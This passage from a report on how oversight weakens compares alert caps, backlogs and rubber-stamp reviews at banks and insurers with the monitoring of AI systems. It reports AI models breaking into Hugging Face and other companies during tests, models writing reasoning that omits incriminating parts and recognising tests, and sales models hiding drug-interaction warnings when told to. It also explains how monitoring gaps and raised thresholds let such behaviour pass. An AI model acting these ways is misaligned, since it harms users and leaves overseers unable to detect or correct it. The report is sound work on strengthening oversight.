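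The bank also had direct evidence of what it was missing. Since at least 2007 it had run below-threshold tests on several scenarios. The December 2009 memo reported on 47 cases from just outside the threshold, 17 of which had led to a suspicious activity report. The memo gives this as 26%, but 17 of 47 is 36%, and prosecutors quoted the figure without correcting it. The error understated the problem, though even 26% would have been a strong argument for lowering the threshold. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly have been between 22% and 50%.

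The results in 2011 were as bad or worse. In November the employee who ran the tests told the AML officer that over the past year, between 30% and 80% of the sampled cases had warranted a report, depending on the scenario. FinCEN puts the average at 50%. Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank did not have enough people to investigate the additional alerts.

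In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests because they kept turning up suspicious cases that it had no staff to pursue. In the minutes, the bank instead justified the decision by claiming that most of the suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The analysis behind this claim used a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers crossed the threshold, and it ignored how long they took.

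Stopping the tests can't have saved much, since they covered only small samples. It mainly removed the evidence against the caps. Anyone who proposes ending an inexpensive test should therefore have to include its latest results in the proposal.

### The cap that came back as a threshold

A new AML officer joined the bank in July 2012 and ordered staff to stop limiting the number of alerts from the scoring tool. In February 2013 staff replaced the limit with fixed score thresholds, but they chose thresholds that would still produce roughly 500 alerts a month. The tool went on to produce between 380 and 610. The caps on the scenarios remained until 2014.

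The new setting was a slight improvement, because with a fixed score the number of alerts can rise when suspicious activity rises. But the bank had derived the score from its old quota and did not adjust it to the risk afterwards. An auditor can't detect this from the software's settings alone, because they don't show whether the company chose the threshold to suit its staffing or the risk. The auditor has to ask how the company arrived at the threshold and see the tests that support it.

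The bank later reanalysed six months of transactions without the caps and with better coverage. This produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 suspicious activity reports, on transactions worth about $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late reports to the suppressed alerts. The bank had capped its alerts since at least 2009, so it presumably missed many more cases in the years that nobody reanalysed.

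Yet only about one in eleven of the additional alerts led to a report, compared with about half of the cases in the below-threshold tests, so the yield seems to have dropped sharply as the bank looked beyond the cases nearest the threshold. At an hour per alert, the additional work would have occupied 31 people for the six months, about as many investigators as the bank had in 2012. By 2018 it employed 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts. The caps had clearly saved it a lot of money. Removing every limit would have caught more criminals, but investigators would have spent most of the additional time on harmless customers, so the bank needed a way to decide how far below the threshold to look.

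### Estimating what a monitor misses

A company can use below-threshold testing to answer that question for an AI system too. Suppose a monitor scores sessions from 0 to 100 and raises an alert at 80. Last month 1,000 sessions scored between 75 and 80, and nobody reviewed them. The company picks 50 of them at random, and reviewers judge 15 to be harmful.

That is 30% of the sample, so the best estimate is that about 300 of the 1,000 sessions were harmful. The standard error of this percentage is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The 95% range extends roughly two standard errors each way, from 17% to 43%, which means the monitor missed between 170 and 430 harmful sessions in this band.

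The estimate is rough, but it took only 17 hours of reviewing and is good enough to act on, because even its lowest plausible figure means that one session in six was harmful. A sample of 200 with the same share of harmful sessions would narrow the range to about 240 to 360, but reviewing it would take 67 hours.

Reviewing the whole band at 20 minutes a session would take 333 hours a month, or about two and a half more reviewers. The company would spend about 67 minutes of work on each harmful session it found, or between 45 minutes and two hours if the estimate is off. It can then test the next bands down and compare them. With some invented results, the comparison might look like this:

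| Score | Sessions | Share harmful | Harmful sessions | Review time for each one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 to 80 | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 1.1 hours |
| 70 to 75 | 1,000 | 8% | 80 | 4.2 hours |
| 65 to 70 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 33 hours |

How far to lower the threshold depends on the harm. For spam, the company might leave it at 80 and accept the losses. For fraud against elderly people, it would probably go down to 75 or 70, and for help with a biological weapon, 33 hours is well worth spending. If the company can't afford the reviewers it needs by its own figures, it can still record the estimate of 300 missed sessions and have a senior manager sign it. U.S. Bancorp's committee had such estimates, and the bank stopped producing them.

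A sample from just below the threshold will never include a harmful session that the software scores at 3, and a kind of misuse that nobody had thought of is likely to score that low. A random sample of all sessions could include such cases, but if one session in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. The company will learn more by planting realistic examples of misuse and counting how many become alerts.

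### OpenAI's monitoring since August 2026

Developers also have to monitor the models they use themselves in training, tests and office work. The main danger there is that a model does something unauthorised by itself, without any malicious user. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described a much larger system for detecting this.

In the first stage, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use increasing amounts of computing power. The investigators examine the model's tool use, its written reasoning where available, and the whole sequence of events, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

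OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the case looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

At U.S. Bancorp, when nobody reviewed an alert, the customer went on sending money. Under OpenAI's rule, an unresolved top-priority alert stops the work. A shortage of reviewers therefore slows research, which gives researchers a reason to want more reviewers. They also have a reason to want fewer alerts, so somebody outside the research teams should control the alert thresholds. The rule works only if staff will pause an expensive training run when they are still unsure about an alert, even at three in the morning.

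Screening with detectors that use little computing power makes it practical to check everything. Suppose, for illustration, that a full investigation uses as much computing power as the activity it examines. Investigating everything would then double the computing power needed. If detectors use 2% as much as the activity and pass on 18% of it for investigation, checking adds only 20%. Other developers use the same design against misuse by customers. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes research by Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which detectors inside the model pass doubtful cases to a second model that uses more computing power. Anthropic's version examines the request and the answer together, while Google DeepMind's examines only the request. In Google DeepMind's work on cyberattacks, known jailbreaks succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method. That rate would be tolerable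 for many harms, but an attacker who can try hundreds of times will probably get through.

OpenAI now requires the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all tests that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement extends to any use with tools. To expand the monitoring and secure its research systems, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, and many other jobs had to wait until it moved them to safer environments.

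OpenAI made work wait for its safeguards, whereas TD Bank ran Zelle for almost six years before giving it a proper monitoring scenario. This decision to wait is the most convincing part of OpenAI's announcement, because the company accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. It was also acting under pressure, weeks after a public failure.

### What the monitoring had left out

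Before August, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every training run or every use of a model with tools. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that outside evaluators reviewed the system from 21 July to 11 August. They estimated that 75% to 94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, and that the figure for its internal coding agents was 99.2%. The monitor did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the review began, although OpenAI's own account lists the most advanced of these runs among its earlier priorities. The two accounts may refer to different monitors.

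These figures are far better than TD Bank's, whose software checked 8% of transactions. But high average coverage is not very reassuring if the gaps are in the riskiest places. For example, during reinforcement learning a model tries unfamiliar actions, often before the developer has finished its safeguards, and it may have access to tools and internal networks. A developer that leaves 5% of its traffic unmonitored should know whether that 5% is routine formatting jobs or agents trying to break into computers.

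*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reached this conclusion after studying the attack, so it is little evidence of how the monitoring would handle an unfamiliar one. But it suggests that wider coverage would have helped more than a better detector.

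Developers other than OpenAI also had such gaps. In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning from Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, that companies often use their newest models internally before putting safeguards in place. Chan called this "potentially a factor" in recent incidents but did not link it to a particular one. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude models that hacked three companies during tests ran without the monitoring it applies to its public versions.

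A developer can have a good reason to switch off some safeguards in a test. If a model refuses to attempt a cyberattack, the test can't measure how good it is at cyberattacks. But that reason applies to safeguards that block the model's actions, not to a monitor that only observes the test and alerts staff, which doesn't affect the result unless the model notices it and behaves differently. So a developer that turns off the refusals should normally leave the monitoring on, especially as monitoring matters more in a dangerous test than in ordinary use.

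Monitoring internal use can produce few enough alerts for a small team to review. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that an earlier OpenAI system checked tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, and about 1,000 of them led to moderate-severity alerts. Many of those came from staff who were deliberately testing the system, and no real session reached the highest severity level. If each alert took 20 minutes to review, 1,000 alerts would take 333 hours, or about half of one reviewer's time over the five months. Complicated cases surely take longer, but four or five people could handle all 1,000 alerts even at three hours each.

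That workload is tiny compared with U.S. Bancorp's, possibly because serious misbehaviour was rare. The threshold may also have been too high, which reviewers could discover only by sampling the cases below it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (late October 2026) lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways the company evaluates its monitoring. Such audits can serve the same purpose as below-threshold testing if they include sessions that raised no alert.

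### Whether OpenAI will keep paying

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. The increase in the company's total computing use depends on how much it monitors. If the monitored work takes up a tenth of its computing power, monitoring adds 2% to the total, and if it takes up half, monitoring adds 10%. OpenAI did not disclose the monitored share in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A spokesperson said that the cost reflected internal research and that the company would not pass it on to customers.

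OpenAI therefore has to absorb the cost, and it doesn't expect to make a profit before 2030. Every chip that runs an investigator is also unavailable for training or for paying customers. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but that whether it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

There are some reasons for optimism. Models of a given quality tend to become cheaper to run, so next year's investigators may do the same work for less. Better detectors would also send them fewer harmless cases. OpenAI has reason to fear another public failure, especially while it prepares to sell shares. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still presented monitoring as one of the company's main safeguards, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) in early December covers the monitoring of both training and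 internal use. These documents show that the company has not abandoned the system, though U.S. Bancorp also kept its software running during the years it capped the alerts.

Technical changes may be making models harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how far a monitor can rely on a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. It measures how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which gives a monitor less to read, and how well they control what they write, which could let them leave out incriminating parts. More capable base models and some changes in architecture improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second.

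The researchers call these measures imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Developers would then have to rely more on detectors inside the model and on long investigations of its actions. Investigators that now find a plan written in plain English would have to infer it from hundreds of separate steps, which takes more computing power. Equally good monitoring may therefore not get cheaper, even if the price of computing keeps falling.

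The 20% will probably fall, because a company under financial pressure will try to cut any cost that large. The easiest way is to raise the threshold at which detectors trigger an investigation. In the illustration above, halving the number of investigations cuts the total from 20% to 11%. The detectors would still run on every token, so OpenAI could still truthfully describe its coverage as complete. A better detector that sent on fewer harmless cases would save just as much. OpenAI already tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and it could tell which kind of saving it had made by running the old and new settings on the same cases.

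## Human review of flagged cases

U.S. Bancorp saved money on human review by capping the number of alerts that reached its reviewers. Other companies let the alerts through but fell behind on reviewing them, or had staff sign off on cases without reading them.

### What a reviewer has to do

Suppose monitoring flags a conversation in which a user asks an AI assistant how to get into an elderly relative's bank account. The reviewer has to read the conversation itself, because the software's summary may leave out that the user holds a power of attorney. They need enough time and knowledge to tell a helpful grandchild from a thief. They must be free to disagree with the software without losing a bonus because the review took longer. They also have to record their reasons so that a colleague can later judge whether the decision was sound.

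The reviewer may need to see related cases too. Block, which owns the payment app Cash App, filed a single suspicious activity report that covered 91 people, 16,811 accounts and 19,518 transactions worth $1.6 million, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* (2025). That averages about $82 per transaction and little more than one transaction per account. A reviewer who looked at only one of those accounts would have seen nothing worth reporting. Similarly, if a user spread a harmful project over fifty accounts, a reviewer at an AI company who read the requests from only one would miss it.

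### More cases than hours

Suppose a company's software flags 6,000 cases a month and a proper review takes 12 minutes. The company needs 1,200 hours of reviewing, but it has five reviewers with 130 hours each, or 650 hours in total.

If the reviewers keep to 12 minutes per case, they close 3,250 cases a month and leave 2,750 open. After six months, the backlog is 16,500 cases and a new case waits about five months. After a year, the wait is about ten months. The team can instead review every case without a backlog by spending 6.5 minutes on each.

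Which approach finds more real cases depends on how many a hurried reviewer misses. Suppose that 300 of the 6,000 cases are real, and that reviewers recognise 90% of these when they spend 12 minutes on each case but only 60% when they spend 6.5 minutes. Suppose also that the 3,250 highest-scoring cases include 80% of the real ones.

| Approach | Real cases found each month | Cases added to the backlog |
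|---|---|---|
| Enough staff, 12 minutes each | 270 | 0 |
| Too few staff, 12 minutes each, random order | 146 | 2,750 |
| Too few staff, 12 minutes each, highest scores first | 216 | 2,750 |
| Too few staff, 6.5 minutes each | 180 | 0 |

With these figures, the short-staffed team does best if it reviews the highest-scoring cases properly and lets the rest wait. Hurrying is worse than this but better than taking cases in random order. Letting cases wait also creates a backlog that a manager can count and report to a director, who can ask for more staff. A case closed after a hurried review looks the same as one reviewed carefully. However, if the company judges the review team by its backlog, the team has an incentive to hurry.

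### Alerts that waited at HSBC and Block

In 2010, examiners found 17,000 unreviewed alerts at HSBC's US bank. Between 2006 and 2009, about 200 of the bank's more than 16,000 employees worked in compliance, and only some of them worked on money laundering. ProPublica, summarising the Senate's 2012 report on the bank, writes that HSBC kept this staff small to cut costs. Members of the anti-money-laundering group told the Senate's investigators that understaffing was a key problem.

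Ten reviewers could have cleared the backlog of 17,000 alerts in a little over four months at 20 minutes an alert, or in about 13 months at an hour each, if no new alerts had arrived. The bank's larger problem was activity that could never produce an alert because no one monitored it. For three years, the US bank did no money-laundering monitoring of its transactions with HSBC banks in other countries, and it accepted $15 billion in banknotes from them. If it had monitored those transactions, the backlog would presumably have been much longer. A company that reports its backlog should therefore also report how much of its activity it monitors.

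HSBC's US bank eventually increased its full-time anti-money-laundering staff from 92 in January 2010 to about 880 in May 2012, according to the Department of Justice.

Block's backlog grew from about 18,000 alerts in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020. According to the New York regulator, it grew because Block failed to predict how many alerts its new customers would generate and how many staff it would need, and because its new monitoring tools raised more alerts.

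If that growth took two years, about 6,300 more alerts arrived each month than Block's analysts closed. At 12 minutes per alert, ten more reviewers would have stopped the backlog from growing. Money-laundering alerts often take longer, and at an hour each, Block would have needed nearly 50. Block could probably have afforded either number, since its revenue was $21.9 billion in 2023, though the company was smaller in 2018. Clearing the backlog later was much more expensive, because 169,000 alerts at an hour each would take one person more than a hundred years.

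Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days to review an alert and recommend whether to report it. Between February 2021 and September 2022, Block took an average of 70 days to begin investigating a case and 129 days to file the report. Some reports came more than a year after the alert, and the customers could keep using the app during these delays.

Block paid a $40 million penalty and agreed to an independent monitor for a year. It did not admit the findings, according to Claims Journal's *Jack Dorsey’s Block to Pay New York $40 Million* (2025), so the figures are the regulator's. But they are counts of alerts and days from an examination of the company's records, which makes them harder to dispute than a judgement about motives.

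### Signatures on unread papers

In 23 US states and jurisdictions, mortgage companies had to go to court to take a house from a borrower who had stopped paying. An employee swore in an affidavit that the company held the mortgage and that the borrower was behind on payments. Judges usually decided these cases on the documents, without a trial, so they relied on that employee to have checked the facts.

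Some Wells Fargo employees admitted signing up to 600 documents a day, according to *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), an audit by the US housing department's Office of Inspector General. At that rate, an employee working eight hours without a break would have 48 seconds for each document. Most of them checked only that their own name was typed correctly. The bank had given some of them the title "vice president of loan documentation", though their only duty in that role was signing. One had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller.

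The signers told senior managers that they couldn't handle the workload. In March 2008 the bank responded by cutting the time for processing an affidavit from 5–7 days to 1–2. The papers arrived at nine in the morning and had to be signed by noon. An email encouraged staff to set aside 30 minutes a day for signing, but they often had more than 100 affidavits to sign, which left less than 18 seconds for each.

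One manager began a two-week trial to show how many people the job required. She and her staff read and verified every affidavit before signing it. Within days the unsigned papers had piled up, which was the evidence of a staff shortage she had been looking for. Senior managers noticed the backlog and told her to stop the trial and go back to signing without reading. U.S. Bancorp's managers similarly ended the tests that kept finding missed cases.

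Other banks had practices similar to Wells Fargo's. A team leader at Ally Financial testified that he signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012). In performance reviews, Bank of America expected workers to process as many as 50 documents an hour (National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans*).

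Most of the borrowers had probably missed payments, so many of the unread affidavits may well have been true. But at Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase, the auditors found debts that were unsupported or wrongly added up, the kind of mistake that someone reading the affidavits would catch. The audit process was not ideal, since Wells Fargo insisted that its managers and lawyers attend the interviews and had no chance to comment on the draft. The staff's admissions are still strong evidence because they made them in front of their employer.

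The five companies settled with the federal government and 49 states for $25 billion in 2012. The settlement required signers to base each affidavit on their own review of reliable evidence, and it required the companies to train them. A company can follow the review rule only if it hires enough signers, and the Wells Fargo manager was trying to work out how many that was.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

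Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, uses software called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to check bills for common tests and treatments. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on Cigna's list of those for which it considers the treatment appropriate, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a company doctor. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

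That adds up to 100 hours of medical work. At 12 minutes a claim, the reviews would have taken 60,000 hours, enough to occupy about 230 doctors for the two months. Former Cigna doctors said they approved the denials in batches without seeing a patient's records. One said 50 claims took ten seconds. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had handled.

Cigna's savings depended on not reviewing the claims. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor read the file, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills than to deny them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Cigna would have lost money on the change if a nurse and a doctor had read each file.

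Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, partly because he had no previously documented deficiency, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. An insurer that uses appeals to estimate its error rate will learn about the patients with the most time and knowledge, but very little about the other 95%.

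Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and said that it speeds up payments to doctors. It added that the check happens after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. The tool covers about 50 low-cost services, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the tool's development, argued that reviewing every rejection by hand would add to the cost of medicine.

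Matching two codes is simple, and an insurer that tested the list well could reasonably let software do it. But the letter to van Terheyden said that his test was not "medically necessary" and carried a doctor's signature, so he had reason to think a doctor had considered his case. If Cigna had told patients that software had rejected a combination of codes, more of them might have asked for a review.

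Members sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In 2025 a federal judge, Dale Drozd, let part of the case proceed. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a case if true. Cigna's health plans require a medical director to decide what is medically necessary, and Drozd rejected the company's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025)). He dismissed other claims, including those of three plaintiffs whose bills had not gone through PxDx. The two sides were still arranging witness interviews in August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)).

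A similar suit against UnitedHealth, over an algorithm called nH Predict, has survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). The pressure to save continues, and in September 2026 Cigna announced a $3 billion productivity drive that includes automating processes and using AI (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Cigna unveils $3B productivity initiative, including use of AI*). A more efficient claims department could use the time it saves to read difficult files, or it could employ fewer doctors to read them.

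### Product reviews at Meta and reviews of AI-written code

Technology companies also have people review new features before launch. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reviewers used to consider whether a feature might invade privacy or harm children. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk reviews. The product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

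Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping people for new and complex ones. This makes sense if the company sorts the cases correctly, since most changes to an app are small. But NPR found that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. The sorting also depends on answers from a team that wants to launch. A product manager who sees no risk to teenagers will say so on the form, but an experienced reviewer might have asked a question that isn't on it. To find out how often risks are missed this way, Meta could have reviewers assess a random sample of the automatic approvals from scratch.

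Programmers are short of review time for a different reason. AI tools write code much faster than people can read it, and in most software companies a second programmer is supposed to read each change before it takes effect. In *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, compared teams and found that those using AI heavily completed 98% more changes and took 91% longer to review each one. That time includes waiting, so the increase may reflect longer queues rather than more careful reading.

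Code still seems to need at least as much checking as it did before programmers used AI. CodeRabbit, which sells an automated reviewer, examined 470 changes to public projects in late 2025 and found about 10.8 problems per change written with AI, compared with 6.5 per change written by people alone. In a survey of more than 1,100 programmers published in January 2026 by Sonar, which also sells code-checking tools, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to be correct, but only 48% said they always checked it before submitting it. Both companies profit from the idea that reviewers need help, and CodeRabbit counted the problems with its own tool.

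### Reviewers who trust the software too much

Reviewers with more time can still miss errors, because people tend to accept a computer's advice even when they could see that it is wrong (automation bias). In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that usually pointed out when something needed attention. When it failed to, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% on the same events for students without the computer. Students with the computer also often followed wrong recommendations that their other instruments contradicted.

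Professionals make the same mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the ratings wrong on purpose.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
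| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group had only five radiologists, and even they were wrong more often than right after bad advice. Suppose the software is right nine times in ten. An inexperienced reader with the accuracy in this table would be right about 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20), so a company that paid for this reviewer would get worse decisions than from the software alone.

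One remedy is to have reviewers examine the evidence and write down an opinion before they see the software's recommendation. This takes longer, so a company with few reviewers might do it only for the most serious alerts and a random share of the others. The company can also use the disagreements between reviewers and the software to find where the software tends to be wrong.

### What an AI reviewer could save

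Given these weaknesses, a company may reasonably ask whether it needs human reviewers at all. Suppose a reviewer costs $50 an hour, so a 12-minute review costs $10, and an AI model can read a case for ten cents. Reviewing the 6,000 monthly cases from the earlier example would cost $60,000 with people and $600 with the model.

A more careful arrangement has people review the cases where the model has low confidence and redo a random sample of those it closes by itself. If 15% of the cases are low-confidence, people review 900 of them in 180 hours. Redoing 200 of the cases the model closed takes another 40 hours. This costs $11,600 in total, which still saves about 80%, and takes only 220 of the 650 available hours. The company could use some of the remaining time to lower its alert threshold and find cases it now misses.

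The model also reads cases at the same speed all day and can compare hundreds of linked accounts. But it is likely to repeat its mistakes. If one of ten human reviewers doesn't recognise a new kind of fraud, the other nine may still catch it, whereas a company that relies on a single model will miss nearly every instance of a fraud the model doesn't recognise, and criminals who find the gap can keep using it. The risk is greater if the same model also raised the alerts, because it may overlook the same things at both stages.

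Reviewers also need regular practice at catching errors. A reviewer who sees nothing but routine closures, 200 a month and nearly all of them correct, will probably start to skim.

### Testing reviewers with planted cases

A company can test both human and AI reviewers by slipping cases with known answers into their queue. Airports test luggage screeners this way, using software that adds the image of a gun or a bomb to an X-ray of an ordinary bag. An officer who spots the image learns immediately that it was a test.

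Planted cases may also help reviewers pay attention. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Most alerts are false, so reviewers' work is closer to the search for rare tools.

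For an AI product, a test could go as follows:

1. Staff outside the review team write 100 harmful cases based on past incidents, and 100 harmless ones that look suspicious. Without the harmless cases, a reviewer who flags everything would get a perfect score.
2. They add a misleading recommendation from the software to some of the cases, which measures how far reviewers defer to it.
3. They mix the cases into the ordinary queue over several weeks, so that reviewers can't recognise them by their timing or format.
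4. They compare the decisions with the known answers, and remove the planted cases before anyone suspends a real user or makes a report to the authorities.

The number of cases limits what the company can conclude. Suppose human reviewers catch 80 of the 100 harmful cases and the model catches 88. The standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points (√(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.88 × 0.12/100)), so the eight-point advantage could easily be luck. With 400 cases and the same rates, the standard error falls to 2.6 points and the advantage is fairly clear. At 12 minutes per case, human reviewers need 80 hours for those 400 cases, and the company can spread that work over several months.

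Planted cases can make a reviewer look better than they are. Staff base these cases on incidents they already know about, while real offenders try new methods. AI models may also detect that a case is a test, as they sometimes do in testing before release. A company can reduce both problems by adding real cases that later turned out to be harmful, such as a conversation that a reviewer closed a month before the user's victim complained.

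### Instructions that put sales first

A company also controls its AI reviewer's instructions and can write them to save money. An instruction such as "Close the case unless you are certain" would quickly shrink the backlog. Research on AI sales assistants suggests that such instructions can have a large effect.

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *The Missing Red Line*, tested eight models in 32 situations where a sale could hurt the customer, such as when someone on blood thinners asks about a supplement. Each situation came with five sets of instructions, ranging from neutral to the most extreme, which told the model that revenue was the only measure and that it should leave out warnings that might make a customer hesitate. One AI model played the customer, and another scored the conversation from 1 (protected the customer) to 10 (complied fully with harmful instructions). The researchers counted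 scores of 7 or more as catastrophic failures.

Under the most extreme instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 had no such failures and GPT-5.2 had them in 2% of cases. The other six models ranged from 17% for Llama 3.3 70B to 41% for Grok 4.1. Grok told the user on blood thinners that the supplement had no known interactions. Five of the eight models complied somewhat more when the possible harm was worse, and the other three showed no clear relationship between compliance and severity of harm.

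The percentages are less exact than they look. With 32 situations at each level, a single failure is 3%, so a rate of 2% must come from repeated runs or from several levels combined, and the paper doesn't make clear which. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the conversations and also got the best result. To check for favouritism, Petrova and Burden also had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score 450 conversations, and all three rated Claude models higher by similar margins. Human scores for 100 conversations also agreed closely with Opus 4.5's. Favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain such large differences between models.

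The models in the study were selling products, not reviewing alerts, and developers have since released newer ones. A model reviewer told to close cases quickly might behave better than a sales model told to hide warnings, or its failures might be harder to notice. Still, the study gives a company good reason to test a model reviewer under the exact instructions it will use. Staff can run the same planted cases with those instructions and with neutral ones. If the model catches 88 of 100 harmful cases under neutral instructions and 70 under the real ones, the instructions account for most of the difference. The company can rewrite them in an afternoon.

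A company that uses an AI reviewer should repeat the test whenever someone changes the wording of the reviewer's instructions. A bank that wants its analysts to hurry has to tell dozens of people, and some of them will object or write a memo. But one employee can change an AI reviewer's instructions with a single sentence, and the model will then apply it to every case.

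## Warning signs and how to measure them

A company whose checks are weakening usually has the figures that would show it. TD Bank's anti-money-laundering staff had many such figures, but few reached the directors. A board member, auditor or regulator can learn much more by calculating ten measures from a few records. The method suits a deployer with one AI product, and a developer can apply it to each of its models.

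### Records to ask for

The inspector should ask for exports from the company's systems, since a slide shows only what its author chose to include. Two years of data are enough to see a trend. The list is short:

- payroll, software and computing bills for each check, from the finance department;
- the number of sessions for each product, from billing or server logs, because the monitoring team may not count products it doesn't monitor;
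- launch dates of products and features, and which of them the monitoring covers;
- the change log for rules, thresholds, tests and AI reviewers' instructions, including anything staff switched off;
- the results of every below-threshold test;
- every alert, with the times at which it was raised, opened and closed, and the decision;
- the written conditions for each release, with any exceptions;
- findings by auditors and testers, with their original due dates;
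- starting dates, leaving dates and pay of the staff who do the checking;
- the papers the board received, and the internal reports behind them.

If nobody can produce the below-threshold results, the most likely reason is that nobody has run the tests, and the inspector should report that as a finding.

Talking to a few analysts for an hour without their managers is also worthwhile. The Department of Justice quotes an October 2021 chat in which TD's AML staff discussed what criminals thought of the bank's controls. One wrote "Easy target" and added that the bank had not introduced any new scenarios since installing its software.

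### Ten measures

| Measure | Formula | Worrying sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per use | Spending on checks ÷ sessions | Falls | Cheaper software does the same work |
| Coverage | Sessions checked ÷ all sessions | Falls | The growth is in harmless features |
| Age of the newest rule or test | Today's date − date it took effect | Older than the newest product | The new product carries no new risk |
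| Harmful share just below the threshold | Harmful cases ÷ cases sampled there | Rises | Chance, or stricter reviewers |
| Age of the backlog | Median age of open alerts, and number older than 30 days | Rises | Some cases are waiting for the police |
| Median review time | Middle value of closing time − opening time | Falls | Better tools or easier cases |
| Exceptions at release | Releases with an exception ÷ all releases | Rises | One badly chosen condition |
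| Overdue findings | Findings past their original due date ÷ open findings | Rises | A supplier is late with one large repair |
| Turnover and pay | Leavers in a year ÷ average staff; pay ÷ market pay | Turnover rises or relative pay falls | Staff moved to other safety work |
| Reporting gap | Serious findings missing from board papers ÷ all serious findings | Rises | A board committee dealt with them |

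The median age of a backlog of alerts can fall while the backlog gets worse. If 100 alerts have been open for 90 days and 150 new ones arrive this morning, the median age drops from 90 days to zero. The number older than 30 days stays at 100, so the inspector needs both figures.

Overdue findings have to be counted from the original due date. Suppose 12 of 40 open findings have passed that date, and managers have extended the deadlines for ten of them. If the report uses the extended deadlines, the board will read that 5% of findings are overdue, when the true figure is 30%. In a team of five, one departure is 20% turnover, so for small teams it is more useful to ask who left and why than to track the rate.

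The reporting gap counts omissions, but board papers can also contain wrong statements. After another bank's settlement in February 2018, a senior TD executive told TD's AML oversight committee that for each scenario staff did "a lot of analysis and work below each threshold". By then TD had effectively stopped testing below the thresholds. An inspector can catch such errors by picking five reassuring statements from the board papers and asking for the evidence behind each.

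### A deployer over four quarters

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant to small businesses. Use doubles within a year, but the budget for checks stays the same.

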